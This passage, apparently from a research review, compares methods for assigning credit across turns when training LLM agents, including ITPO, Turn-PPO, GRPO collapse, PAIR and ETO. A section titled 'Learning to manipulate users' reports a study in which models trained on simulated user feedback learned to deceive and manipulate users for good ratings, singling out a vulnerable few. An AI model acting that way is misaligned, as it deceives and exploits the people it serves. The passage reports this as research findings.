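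| Implicit reward for each token | 29.8 | 41.0 | 61.4 |
| ITPO | 29.1 | 44.6 | 68.4 |
| ITPO, normalised | 32.5 | 44.8 | 69.2 |

Adding up the log-ratios over each turn worked better than using them token by token for writing and medical advice, but for tutoring it worked better only after the researchers normalised them. Token rewards kept changing during training, while the ranking of turns settled quickly. In one tutoring conversation, the first turn, which resolved an ambiguity, had the highest reward from the twentieth training step onwards. Three people picked the best and worst turns in 32 conversations, and the normalised version matched 48 of their 64 choices, when 16 matches would be expected by chance.

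These results support the idea that a log-ratio can identify an early turn that mattered later, but they do not show that DPO would learn to use it, because the policy learned through online reinforcement learning and the main results include no DPO baseline.

Related methods for collaborative assistants also score turns by what follows them. Wang and colleagues took their tutoring and writing set-ups from CollabLLM, which estimates a reply's reward by sampling possible continuations of the conversation and then trains with PPO. SWEET-RL, another method for multi-turn agents, uses a separate model to reward individual turns.

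### What researchers now use for long tasks

Online reinforcement learning has become the usual choice for training agents on long tasks. *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) explains that good step-by-step examples of complex interactions are hard to obtain, whereas an environment can often provide a reward at the end. *PAIR* (Kim, In and colleagues, 2026) describes GRPO as widely used for such agents because it is simple and performs well.

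But online training has its own credit problem. In its usual multi-turn form, GRPO gives every token in a trajectory the same advantage, so a sensible opening shares the blame for a later mistake. Li and colleagues compared GRPO with two versions of PPO, whose critic estimates the value of intermediate states. One version treats each token as an action, and turn-PPO treats each complete message as one. The tasks were WebShop and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes to marked squares. Sokoban requires foresight because some pushes are impossible to undo. The figures are average rewards, which the two tasks measure on different scales:

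| Task and model | GRPO | PPO by token | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B without long reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B with long reasoning | collapsed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | collapsed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | collapsed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

GRPO's training collapsed in three of the five cases. In the WebShop case, removing the KL penalty or changing how the algorithm scales rewards did not help, and more varied prompts only delayed the collapse. The critic appears to matter most for Sokoban, where early moves can ruin the puzzle. The WebShop scores are not comparable with those of ETO or DMPO, because the models and instructions differ. Li and colleagues prefer online training because good data is hard to get, but they did not run DPO.

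Rewarding individual steps can also go wrong. Kim and colleagues looked in a model's internal activity for signals that its latest step was correct, to use as rewards. After an earlier mistake, most of these signals reflected whether a step fitted the conversation so far rather than whether it was correct, so they gave a higher score to a step that continued the mistake than to one that repaired it. Training on such a reward would discourage the model from changing course, which steering requires. Signals from the model's attention patterns, which show what earlier text it draws on, were more reliable in these cases, and PAIR uses them to correct the others.

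### Learning to manipulate users

Training on user feedback can also produce unwanted goal-directed behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive them to get positive ratings. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise them and behaved appropriately with most of the others.

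The researchers trained the models with KTO, a loss related to DPO. KTO uses the same log-ratio between policy and reference policy but learns from single responses marked good or bad instead of pairs. The researchers collected new data over several rounds, which gave the models repeated chances to learn what each kind of user approved of.

The models changed their behaviour according to how a particular user was likely to react, which is better evidence of steering than a high average score. The experiment also shows that a simple loss on labelled text can produce such behaviour when the labels reward it. In an offline run, the model would not repeatedly discover such behaviour, but it could still learn manipulation if the recorded conversations already contained manipulative replies that users had rated highly. The experiment does not show whether the models represented approval as a goal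 or had learned separate habits for different users.

### Confounds and missing tests

The benefit of fresh data is uncertain because other things change along with it. A second round of ETO adds new failures, but also more training and more attempts at each task. No study described here compares offline and online DPO using the same number of judged trajectories on a multi-turn task. When the winning trajectories come from an expert, they also give the model information that it would not get from a comparison between two of its own attempts.

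The trained models are small, mostly between 1 and 14 billion parameters, and larger models may respond differently. Song and colleagues suggest that ETO helps weaker agents more, because a 13-billion-parameter Llama gained less than the 7-billion-parameter one. The evidence for this is weak, since the larger model gained less only on ScienceWorld. On WebShop it gained 0.044 and the smaller model gained 0.043.

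A test of steering needs conditions that change during the conversation. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe such a test in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*. A user first states a problem with some wrong details, then corrects them one at a time. Models often kept to their earlier reasoning after the correction, even though they could solve the same problem when a single prompt contained all the right information. GPT-4o classified the errors in the multi-turn tests and attributed between 70% and 90% of them to the model's own earlier replies.

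Chen and colleagues address this with GRPO. One part of the reward is for a correct final answer, and another is higher when the original model would be likely to give the same reply if it had all the correct information at once. Their test would suit DPO models too. A model trained on whole conversations might learn to revise its plan, or to continue confidently because most winning conversations in its data never needed a revision. The DPO studies above do not report such a test.

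Only one of these experiments tests the model on longer interactions than it trained on. Truong and colleagues limited trajectories to three turns during training and varied the limit during testing. Accuracy on GAIA rose from 21.3% with a limit of three turns to 29.9% with five, 37.0% with seven and 41.7% with ten. The model could evidently use the extra turns, but the untrained planner might also have improved with them, and Truong and colleagues don't report its scores at the shorter limits.
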